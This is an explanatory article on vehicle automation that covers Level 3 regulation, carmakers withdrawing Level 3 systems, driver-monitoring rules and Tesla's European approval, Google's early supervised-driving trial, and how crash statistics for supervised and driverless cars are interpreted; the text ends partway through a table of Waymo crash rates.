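In ten seconds, the car travels much farther than the distance its sensors are required to cover. A map can show an exit half a kilometre ahead, but an obstacle detected at the required minimum distance is only three or four seconds away. The driver therefore can't have ten seconds to avoid it, so the car has to do that itself. The required detection range gives the car enough room to stop by braking at 5 metres per second squared, with about half a second to spare.

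If avoiding a collision needs harder braking than that, the regulation calls for an emergency manoeuvre. The car brakes as hard as necessary, or steers around the obstacle if that is at least as safe, without waiting for the driver. It may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. The driver's braking overrides the car's only if it is stronger, so a driver who brakes too gently cannot weaken the car's response.

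The driver may also lose the ten seconds entirely. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once and, according to the regulation, may no longer be able to meet all the other requirements. The failure of a single sensor does not normally count as severe, so the car has to keep driving without it during the handoff. In practice, this requires the kind of backup hardware that Brewer and colleagues thought unnecessary in a Level 2 car with an attentive driver.

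The regulation lists roadworks like those in Tongling among the events that should trigger a takeover request, and a Level 3 car must be able to stop for a blocked lane. To be approved for 116 km/h, it would need a detection range of about 122 metres. With a reliable range of 60 metres, the figure from KrASIA's source, the limit would be 80 km/h. The regulation mostly addresses late warnings by requiring better sensors or lower speeds. But the track tests of detection range use road users, and a system that detects a car at 122 metres may not detect a concrete barrier until it is closer.

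### Drive Pilot, and why Mercedes withdrew it

Mercedes-Benz sold the first Level 3 system in the United States, Drive Pilot, which launched there in late 2023 in the S-Class and the electric EQS (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). It worked only below 40 mph, on particular motorways and in ideal weather, according to a Reuters analysis reported by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (*«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028*, 2026). The speed limit more or less confined it to traffic jams. In Germany, Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h.

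MBUSA, the company's American arm, later loosened some of these limits with a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones (MBUSA, 2025). Outside the remaining limits, the person still had to drive.

Ta Nea reports that responsibility passes from the driver to the manufacturer while a Level 3 system is driving, which increases the manufacturer's legal risk. The details depend on national law, because the UN regulation covers the approval of cars but leaves drivers' duties to each country. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving.

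In January 2026 Mercedes suspended Drive Pilot "for now", according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). The revised S-Class came out without it. Ta Nea gives limited demand as the reason, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that engineers were working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, the UN limit, and on a Level 4 system already in road trials in Abu Dhabi.

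Mercedes is instead offering American drivers a supervised car. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that by November 2026 the company had announced a hands-free Level 2 feature for motorways, which works at up to 85 mph and was due in spring 2027. Selected owners in California were to get early access in December. The supervised system's top speed is more than twice that of the American version of Drive Pilot. This doesn't mean that it drives better, since the driver has to make up for whatever the sensors and software lack.

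Other carmakers have reached similar conclusions about the market. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year. Its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not yet high enough to make such systems profitable, according to S&P Global (2026). S&P Global puts the price of Level 3 in Germany at €6,000 to €7,000 and says customers were disappointed by how seldom they could use the system and how often it switched off. Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, shelved its programme in 2025. Ta Nea reports that McKinsey estimated developing a Level 3 system can cost up to $1.5 billion, almost twice as much as a Level 2 system, and that the head of Bosch's North American business said he did not know whether Level 3 would ever make economic sense.

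These withdrawals provide evidence about cost and demand, but little direct evidence about crashes. Still, the commercial problem comes partly from the safety requirements. A system that must detect hazards far enough ahead to stop the car without help, in every condition where it is switched on, will either need expensive sensors or be switched off much of the time.

Some companies expect the costs to fall. Ford plans to introduce Level 3 on certain motorways in 2028, using lidar and charging an extra fee, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). Ford will offer the system on a new electric platform, whose first model is a pickup with a target price of $30,000. General Motors has announced eyes-off driving for the same year, starting with a Cadillac that costs more than $125,000. Honda is aiming for after 2027. China has approved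 its first Level 3 cars, from Changan and BAIC.

### Errors that produce no request

A Level 3 driver does not have to watch for the car's mistakes, which removes the main psychological difficulty of staying vigilant. But if the car does not detect its own failure, it will not ask the driver to take over, and a driver who might have caught the failure in a Level 2 car may miss it because they are reading the news.

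Suppose the driver of a Level 2 car catches four out of five of the software's errors, like the relaxed driver in the first invented example. If the maker now allows that driver to look away, the car is only as safe as before if the software avoids four-fifths of its former errors or recognises them in time to respond. The UN regulation is meant to ensure this by requiring that a single error of perception should not lead to danger, even when no component has failed. The manufacturer must demonstrate its solution to the approval authority's testers. Where there is no specific test, the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. These requirements are sensible, but the testers, like Monkhouse's analysts, can only examine errors that somebody has thought of.

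Handoffs also carry a risk of their own. For a Level 3 car, the simple model becomes

crash risk per mile = *s* + *q* × *p*,

where *s* is the rate of dangerous errors that the car neither recognises nor avoids, *q* is the number of takeover requests per mile, and *p* is the probability that a request ends in a crash. If a car makes a request every 50 miles and one request in 100,000 ends in a crash, handoffs alone cause a crash every five million miles. The maker can reduce this by making the car ask less often or by making each handoff safer.

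The regulation also covers drivers who fall asleep. The car must check for signs that the driver can take over, such as blinking. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it sounds a warning, and after at most 15 seconds it issues a takeover request. The driver then has ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop. The car might therefore drive for 55 seconds after the driver dozed off, which is about two kilometres at 130 km/h. This is acceptable if the car can drive by itself, but it would be alarming in a Level 2 car.

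A driver who is awake but absorbed in something else passes the blink test. He may take more than ten seconds to respond, as the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment did, and by then the car will be braking to a halt. The car can switch off a film on its own screen, but it can't stop him from using a phone or reading a book. Even if the car checks that he has looked up, he may not have understood the traffic. Nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Gothenburg track had their eyes on the road.

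If the driver never responds, the car stops, but a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, as the Honda in San Antonio was. This is presumably why the regulation allows the higher speeds only for cars that can move to the shoulder. However, some roads have no shoulder, and the adjacent lanes may be full.

### Why keep the driver at all

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, concludes in Ta Nea that a car that can drive safely for ten seconds without help, and then bring itself to a stop, has most of the abilities of a driverless car for motorways. A Level 3 car that reaches its limits has to keep driving for at least six seconds, he says, and probably much longer. He suggests that the industry might do better to go straight to Level 4. John Krafcik, the former chief executive of Waymo and now a board member at the electric-car maker Rivian, says, also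 in Ta Nea, that companies and customers who have tried Level 3 have found it not worth the trouble. Waymo built its business on Level 4, so he is hardly neutral, but BMW's and Mercedes' decisions support his claim about the market.

The makers answer that the driver is there mainly to drive the rest of the journey. A private car also has to leave the motorway, cross a town and park, but a company can free the driver for an hour on the motorway without automating those stages. At the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2026, Ford's Doug Field said that the company could start giving people time back right away, and affordably. He also stressed that the system would work only in defined conditions, that the driver would have to retake control when prompted, and that Ford was not announcing a fully autonomous car for consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined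 Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

This answer works well for planned handoffs. The car doesn't depend on the driver for safety when he is due to take over before an exit, because it can stop before the exit if he is asleep. The answer is weaker for unplanned handoffs, such as when fog comes down or a sensor fails. The car will then stop on the motorway unless the driver takes over, so the maker is relying on him for safety as well as convenience. How much it relies on him depends on how safely the car can stop. If the car could always reach the shoulder or a lay-by, a driver who failed to respond would only cause a delay, and the car would be close to Level 4 on that road. If it often has to stop in a live lane, the maker still needs the driver to respond within ten seconds, even though it has allowed him to do something else.

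## Making supervision work: driver monitoring, rules and crash rates

Carmakers that sell supervised cars accept that drivers' attention wanders, but argue that a car can monitor its driver, warn him when he stops paying attention, and block him from using the system if he keeps ignoring the warnings. In *Article 39*, a safety case written for European regulators, Tesla says that the safety of FSD is "not contingent on flawless performance". Driver monitoring, owner education, warnings and limits on the system are supposed to make up for the software's errors.

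In the simple model, this reply lowers the miss rate *m* but not the error rate *e*. Suppose, as an invented example, that attentive drivers miss 10% of the car's dangerous errors and inattentive drivers miss 70%. If drivers are attentive 60% of the time, they miss 34% overall. Monitoring that raised the attentive share to 90% would lower the miss rate to 16%, which would have about the same effect as halving the number of software errors. But monitoring could not lower the miss rate below 10%, because some attentive drivers still react too late.

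### What sensors can tell about a driver

The older method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Power steering already needs a torque sensor to set how much help to give. A hand resting on one side of the wheel pulls on it slightly, so a long spell without torque suggests that nobody is holding it. The sensor can miss a light, balanced grip, so drivers who are holding the wheel are sometimes reminded to hold it. It also can't distinguish a hand from a weight fixed to the rim. Some makers instead fit a rim that senses the touch of skin, which can detect a light grip. Neither sensor shows where the driver is looking. On the Gothenburg test track, drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't have to.

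A gaze camera sits on the steering column or near the mirror, usually with an infrared lamp so that it works at night. Software finds the face, estimates which way the head and eyes point, and assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen or the central screen. Dark glasses or low sun can hide the eyes, so the software can estimate only the direction of the head. A system that measures only direction can also record a driver as watching the road when they are looking at a phone held up in front of the windscreen, as Ford's probably did in Philadelphia.

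Even a perfect gaze camera would measure only where the driver's eyes point, so it would have classed nearly all the drivers who crashed in Gothenburg as attentive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, recommends combining gaze with other measures. Its *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020) suggests the driver's small steering corrections and how quickly they respond to reminders. These come closer to measuring attention, since someone whose mind is elsewhere tends to respond late. In a hands-free car, however, the driver makes no steering corrections to measure.

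### Alerts, lockouts and shared steering

IIHS also recommended what the car should do when the driver stops paying attention. It should start with a brief visual reminder, add a sound or a vibration if the driver does not respond, and then use all three together. Next it should fall back from the vehicle ahead and pulse the brakes. If the driver still does not respond, it should turn on the hazard lights and slow to a stop, preferably on the shoulder. After such a stop, or after too many reminders, the car should disable the automation for the rest of the trip. No carmaker did all of this in 2020. Some cars switched the automation off when the driver ignored the alerts, which left nobody steering if the driver had lost consciousness.

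An alert can end a lapse in attention only after it has begun. A lockout gives the driver a reason to avoid another, but it also leaves all the driving to someone who has just shown that he is not concentrating. Shared steering is meant to prevent lapses, and in the Delft simulator it did somewhat better than steering that the driver had to override. IIHS wanted lane-centring systems to accept small corrections from the driver without switching off, which Tesla's Autopilot did not do at the time. IIHS also advised against letting the car change lanes without the driver's input, even if the car could do so safely in most situations, because drivers then lose track of the traffic around them. It warned that adopting some of these measures without the others could make a system more dangerous.

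Drivers also adapt to the alerts. Homendy says in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that drivers learn the alert sequence and do other things in the gaps. Fourteen people drove Teslas for a month, covering over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, and on average responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. In a companion study, 29 people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were distracted about 30% of the time the system was on.

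Drivers responded quickly and few warnings escalated, so a maker could fairly say that the warnings worked. But a nudge takes a fraction of a second and does not require looking at the road, so drivers who have learned that it silences the car can wait for each warning before nudging again. The studies covered small groups using older systems and measured behaviour rather than crashes, so they leave open how much a better monitor would achieve. They do show that a monitor tested on people in their first week with a car may look more effective than it will be after a month.

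IIHS has since turned its advice into ratings. Its *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* states the main principle that drivers should have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. IIHS engineers try to fool each car by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face, looking down and taking their hands off the wheel, Automotive Fleet reports. In hands-free cars, they also hold a foam block the size of a phone.

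In March 2024, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The acceptable system was Lexus's Teammate, and the marginal ones came from General Motors and Nissan, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Autopilot and FSD were among those rated poor.

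The ratings partly support the makers' reply. If most systems lacked good safeguards, crashes involving them are evidence about weak supervision, not about how safe the best-designed system could be. Automotive Fleet adds that a software update could fix some of the shortcomings. But the ratings measure a car's features, and nobody has yet shown that cars with better scores crash less.

### Europe: UN Regulation 171 and the Dutch approval

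European authorities approve a system before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, the Level 2 counterpart of the automated lane-keeping systems in Regulation 157. Regulation 171 requires camera monitoring of the driver, with progressive alerts for inattention, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*.

FSD did not fit the regulation, so Tesla applied for an exemption under Article 39 of the European Union's vehicle approval law. This article allows exemptions for new technology if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe as the existing rules require. Tesla asked for permission to do the following:

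1. On motorways, start manoeuvres such as lane changes itself, without asking the driver to put his hands on the wheel, provided that the camera can monitor him.
2. Do the same on other roads.
3. Start a manoeuvre even if the car has detected that the driver is inattentive or is already warning him.
4. Corner harder than the regulation allows.
5. In certain cases, exceed the detected speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

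The third request is the most relevant to supervision, because a driver who isn't looking cannot check a lane change. Tesla supports it with data from 513 million lane changes in North America. In only 2.5% of them had the driver received a driver-monitoring warning in the previous seven seconds, which the company takes as a sign of high attentiveness. That is still nearly 13 million lane changes. The figure also counts only the inattention that the monitor detected, so a monitor that missed more would have made drivers look more attentive.

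On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system for use in the Netherlands after testing it for more than a year and a half. RDW stressed that the driver remains responsible. As in the United States, the car monitors the driver's eyes and hands, and it temporarily blocks the system if the driver remains inattentive. RDW added that the European software differs from the American version and that the two are not comparable. This limits what the US investigations, and the American crash data Tesla uses, can show about European cars.

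The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning organisation in Brussels, wrote to RDW within a week. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for the evidence behind the claim that the system improves road safety. It also asked how the car can tell that the driver's hands are available if they are holding a phone, how much hands-off driving slows reactions, and how RDW assessed overreliance after days, weeks and months of use.

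RDW gave a partial answer in June with its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which describes more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also compared data from test cars using FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it, and had its own experts check Tesla's statistics. Much of the material is commercially sensitive and unpublished. Tesla must report on the system every month instead of every year.

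This is far more scrutiny than a Level 2 system gets in the United States, but the explanation describes no study of how owners' attention changes over time. Tesla's European test fleet had trained drivers, whose miss rate is probably lower than that of ordinary customers. RDW reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system since April "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define a relevant incident. If it means a crash, no crashes in 24 million kilometres is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 8 million kilometres. The cars also averaged only about 600 kilometres each, so most of these drivers were still new to the system.

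In April RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly and continuously, but in June it called the system "at least as safe".

### How other countries responded

Finland's transport agency, Traficom, took a positive view of the system overall and accepted that it often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but it also published unusually specific doubts (Traficom, 2026). Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at the agency, described monitoring and intervention by the driver as the system's "primary means of risk management". Traficom pointed out that a hands-off driver has to reach for the wheel before correcting the steering, and that the wheel may be turning at the time. If reaching takes half a second, that is about half the time a driver has in a sudden swerve at motorway speed. The agency also noted that the software reacts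 faster than people do in some situations, so the driver must be able to anticipate its errors, which drivers of a reliable car do badly, by the argument examined here.

Other governments objected mainly to speeding. Drivers could let the car exceed the detected limit by up to 50%. Clubic reports that France's transport minister refused the system in July because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Sweden wanted the EU to reject it unless Tesla removed the option to exceed the limit. The extra speed also affects supervision, because a driver who intervenes needs more distance to stop. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 14 metres from 50 km/h, but 31 metres from 75 km/h.

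The product changed in response to these objections. On 3 November RDW approved a cut in the maximum margin to 10%, which Germany had demanded, and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports a further update with earlier attention warnings and a requirement to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The car now counts distraction during a manoeuvre as a full violation, which partly addresses the concern about lane changes.

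Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) reports that twelve EU countries, including Finland and Italy, allowed the system by 19 November. EU-wide approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, and the twelve represent under 29%. The member states could vote on 15 December 2026. A rejection would also cancel the national approvals, according to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026).

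### China and the United States

In April 2025, less than three weeks after the Tongling crash, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving and not to test unfinished features on customers. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it planned to apply from 2027. The draft would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. The standard would set the same minimum for every maker, whereas the Dutch approval covers one maker's system and its exemptions.

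The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. The NTSB called for monitoring standards in February 2020, after investigating the death of a Tesla driver who was playing a game on his phone when Autopilot steered the car into a motorway divider. In March 2026, in its report on the two Ford crashes, the NTSB called the need urgent. It pointed out that IIHS and the European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for buyers, already use stricter tests. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said she does not use lane centring in her own car because she knows she would get distracted.

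Rules can affect how closely Tesla monitors its drivers. UA.News reports that the company had relaxed its reminders for American drivers while the Dutch regulator, RDW, was approving warnings that come sooner for Dutch ones. American drivers have not had to hold the wheel at any speed since 2024, when Tesla switched to monitoring them by camera. Dutch rules stop a maker from loosening the monitoring on its own, though this does not prove that Dutch drivers supervise better.

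American marketing can also encourage the inattention that driver monitoring is meant to prevent. WDBO reported that Homendy, at the NTSB's hearing on the Ford crashes, showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed.

### Do supervised cars crash less?

If supervision works well enough, cars with partial automation should crash less often than similar cars without it. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. They had expected that it might, partly because drivers using adaptive cruise control tend to follow at longer distances and change lanes less often, both of which should reduce risk.

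Simpler features reduce crashes much more. Homendy cites an earlier IIHS finding that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking together cut rear-end crashes by half. These features intervene only when needed and leave the driver to do all the usual driving, so they add a safeguard without making the driver less attentive.

The 2024 finding does not rule out an effect from partial automation, because drivers must switch it on and most do so only occasionally. If they use it for 10% of their miles and it prevents 30% of the crashes they would have had in those miles, the car's overall crash rate falls by only 3%. Researchers would need about 17,000 crashes in each group of cars to detect a difference that small reliably, but only about 50 rear-end crashes among the cars without the feature to detect a halving of such crashes.

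The same dilution can hide harm. If partial automation doubled the crash rate in those miles, the overall rate would rise by 10%, and researchers would need about 1,700 crashes in each group to be confident of detecting the increase. The IIHS result is therefore evidence against claims of a large benefit or a large harm, but only for fairly simple systems that people used part of the time. ETSC relies on this research when it says there is no convincing evidence of a benefit beyond what crash avoidance features already provide.

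### Tesla's crash figures

Records of which system was on during each mile would avoid the dilution, and Tesla has them. In *Article 39*, Tesla compares miles driven using FSD in North America with miles that people drove themselves in Teslas. Owners covered nearly 2 billion miles using FSD in 2025, over 700 million of them off the motorway. The table gives the reduction in major collisions off the motorway. "Active safety" means features such as automatic emergency braking.

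| Type of road | Compared with manual driving with active safety | Compared with manual driving without active safety |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial roads | 69% lower | 90% lower |
| Urban collectors, which link local streets to arterials | 50% lower | 74% lower |
| Local access streets | 40% lower | 71% lower |

If FSD caused these differences, they would be a strong answer to the argument, because the software and the supervising driver together would crash much less than the driver alone. The comparison is also better than the one with the American average that Tesla has long used in its publicity. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a system used mostly on motorways looks safe compared with all driving. Cars in America are also more than twelve years old on average and often lack emergency braking. Splitting the figures by type of road and comparing Teslas with Teslas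 removes much of both problems.

Tesla says its figures also don't adjust for differences in traffic density, weather, time of day or how complex the situation was. Drivers may switch FSD on when the road is easy and take over when it gets difficult.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crash is four times as likely per mile in hard conditions as in easy ones, whoever is driving. If 10% of FSD miles and 40% of manual miles are hard, FSD will appear to have 41% fewer crashes without having prevented any. Such a difference in conditions would account for the whole difference in crashes on local streets, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the 69% on arterial roads. With the same fourfold risk, drivers would have to never use FSD in hard conditions and do about three-quarters of their manual driving in them.

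The table suggests that the groups of cars and drivers differ. By its figures, manual drivers with active safety features had 48% to 68% fewer major collisions than those without. IIHS found that emergency braking and collision warning halved rear-end crashes, which are only one kind of crash. Tesla's active safety features may do more than that, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The cars without them are probably older, or their owners drive differently. The group using FSD could differ from the manual drivers in similar ways.

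Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. Tesla classes a collision as major if, for example, the airbags deploy, and as minor if the impact nearly sets them off. Knocking down a cyclist at low speed might count as neither. It also matters how recently the automation must have been on before the impact. Tesla's American safety reports use a limit of five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30. If a driver took control six seconds before a crash, the crash would count under NHTSA's order but not in Tesla's reports.

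Tesla also reports 74% to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than in manual driving. Part of this drop is expected, because FSD brakes earlier than people do. But emergency braking in recent Teslas relies on the same cameras as FSD, so if the cameras miss an obstacle, neither system brakes and the event does not appear in the count.

In September 2026 Tesla published European figures in which its customers had 4.1 times fewer crashes with FSD than in manual driving over 100 million kilometres in five countries, Clubic reports. No independent body has audited the data. The sample is also small for measuring serious harm, because at the American rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles, 100 million kilometres of ordinary driving would produce fewer than one death on average.

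Tesla's figures are therefore compatible with a real benefit, perhaps a large one, but they do not establish its size. They also cannot show that drivers supervise well. This matters because the next update could introduce a new error, which would be much more dangerous if drivers had stopped watching. A fairer test would give FSD to a random selection of the owners who want it and compare all of their crashes, including those that happen while they are driving themselves, with the crashes of the owners who had to wait.

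### Why incident counts cannot rank makers

Critics of Tesla sometimes cite the serious Level 2 crashes that makers report to NHTSA. Tesla filed about 85% of these reports through the end of 2025, so on the counts alone its systems would seem far more dangerous than any other maker's.

But the counts depend on how far people drive the cars and how many crashes the maker learns about, as well as how often the cars crash. Suppose two makers have equally safe systems, each with one serious crash per million miles. The first maker's customers drive a billion miles with the system on and have 1,000 crashes, while the second maker's customers drive 200 million miles and have 200. If the first maker's cars automatically report 80% of their crashes, and the second maker hears about only 10% from its customers, the reported counts are 800 and 20. The first maker's count is 40 times higher, although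 its system is just as safe.

NHTSA does not publish the mileage needed to adjust for how much each system is used, and a report does not show whether the automation caused the crash or another car hit the automated car from behind. The reports are still useful for finding individual crashes to investigate, such as the one in New Jersey where a Tesla crossed the median. Ranking makers by their number of reports gives them a poor incentive, because a company that improves its crash detection will file more reports, and one that collects no data will look safest.

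## Google's decision to remove the driver, and the record of driverless cars

In about 2013, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, built a motorway driving system that a driver had to supervise. It lent cars with this system to employees but ended the trial within weeks, gave up driver assistance, and has since worked on cars that need no driver. Waymo says it did this because people supervise reliable machines badly, which is the argument's first point.

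### The employee trial

Google had expected to reach the market quickly with a motorway system, according to Gulf Times' *Google ditches autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. It called the system AutoPilot, which was unrelated to Tesla's product. Test participants could take their hands off the wheel but had to stay alert. Google told them that they would be on camera and that anyone who broke the rules would lose the car, as Crider (2020) reports from a talk by John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo.

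The cameras recorded a man texting, a woman curling her eyelashes and a driver who had fallen asleep. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* reports that others used a laptop or put on make-up, and that the sleeping driver led Google to stop. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) adds that the cars were travelling at up to 56 mph. Core77 quotes Krafcik as saying these people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Bainbridge had described the same difficulty in control-room operators who had to act suddenly.

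Two former Google engineers said the cameras had also recorded employees climbing into the back seat, climbing out of a window and kissing (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2017). A company spokesman disputed this, but said that one employee had rummaged in the back seat for his laptop while the car was moving, and that such behaviour had contributed to the decision to remove the driver.

Trust could develop quickly, even in a sceptic. Chris Urmson, who then ran the project, said that 140 employees had tested the cars (Fortune, 2016). One of them, a Porsche owner, had called the project "stupid" beforehand and afterwards did not want to give the car back.

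The trial supports step 3 of the argument, that drivers watch good software less closely, but is weak evidence of how much less. Google has released video clips and anecdotes, but not what share of the 140 employees misbehaved or how often the software needed their help. Waymo also has a commercial interest in a story that makes its rivals' products look dangerous. The penalty Krafcik described, losing the car, came after the lapse, whereas a modern driver monitoring system sounds an alert within seconds. The trial therefore can't show how the same employees would have behaved with such a system.

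Tesla and Cadillac took the opposite course and sold supervised systems, according to Business Insider. Tesla says an attentive driver with the software is safer than a driver alone. Supervised systems also have the commercial appeal that had attracted Google, since a motorway system can go on sale long before a driverless car is ready. Carmakers that later dropped Level 3, such as BMW, mostly blamed cost and weak demand, so their decisions don't show that they shared Google's view of drivers.

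### What replaces the driver

A driverless car needs backup brakes, steering and computers because nobody is there to take over when the primary ones fail. If a brake controller fails once in 100,000 hours and the car needs one minute to reach a safe stop, the chance that an independent backup with the same failure rate fails during that minute is about one in six million.

Duplicating a controller works only if the car detects the first failure. If the car drove for another 1,000 hours without detecting it, the chance that the second controller would also fail would be about 1%. Driverless cars therefore have to test their own components continually. Duplication does not help with software mistakes, but using different kinds of sensor can reduce perception errors, because fog or glare that blinds a camera may not affect radar.

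The developer also has to enforce the operational design domain, which in many supervised cars is partly the driver's job. It does this with maps, weather limits and software that keeps the car inside the permitted area. Regulators may also help set the domain. In November 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain for Waymo that included San Diego and Sacramento, according to a letter from the company to another state agency.

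A company that owns its cars can, within hours, restrict where and in what conditions they drive. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and did not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo changed its maps and weather limits for the whole fleet the same day.

When a driverless car cannot continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the right manoeuvre depends on what has gone wrong. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could not cope with unlit traffic lights, so they stopped and blocked other traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Stopping is reasonable when one car cannot continue, but a power failure affects many cars at once, and together they can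 block ambulances.

In the worst known case, a driverless car did harm by pulling over. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the taxi set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver would very probably have stayed stopped. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they responded to a collision.

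### Remote staff

Waymo's cars can also get help from people in an office. The NTSB defines this remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives to a driverless car. The staff answer questions that the software sends, but they do not watch the road for each car, so they do not catch silent failures, which produce no question.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows how little remote agents can do in an emergency. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services after the collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

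Remote staff have far more time than a supervising driver when the car stops before asking, but they can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software asked an agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, also in Novi, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) recounts. Here the software had done the cautious thing and a human overruled it. (Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did.)

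### How many miles it takes to prove safety

With no driver to catch the software's errors, the developer has to find every dangerous one through testing, simulation or accidents on the road. But the developer can also measure the software's error rate directly by counting crashes.

Serious crashes are so rare that this takes an enormous distance. In the United States there have been about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If a car has a true rate of *r* fatal crashes per mile, the chance that it drives *N* miles without one is e^(−*rN*), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718. This chance falls below 5% once *rN* exceeds 3. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet must therefore drive

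3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

without a single fatal crash. One fatal crash raises the distance to about 395 million miles.

The distance also depends on how much safer the car is, since a large difference takes less driving to detect than a small one. The last row of the table allows an 80% chance of success, and the first row allows slightly more.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
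|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Waymo's cities (3.77 per million miles), if the true rate is 80% lower | Just under 2 million |
| Fewer fatal crashes than human drivers (1.2 per 100 million miles), if none occurs | 250 million |
| Fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | About 12 billion |

Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 12 billion miles would take about 60 years. Developers therefore rely on less serious crashes, which happen often enough to measure. Waymo explained in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that its 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but that rarer, more severe ones need more miles. The method's weakness is that a car could avoid most minor crashes and still make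 an unusual error that kills someone.

Software updates make it harder to judge the safety of both driverless and supervised cars from their past records. The miles accumulate over many versions of the software, so a good record for last year's version is only indirect evidence about the safety of the version in use now.

### Waymo's crash record

On its Safety Impact web page, Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. The Waymo data cover 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the areas around San Francisco and Atlanta. The human benchmark uses police crash reports and traffic counts from the same counties, with more weight given to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

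| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
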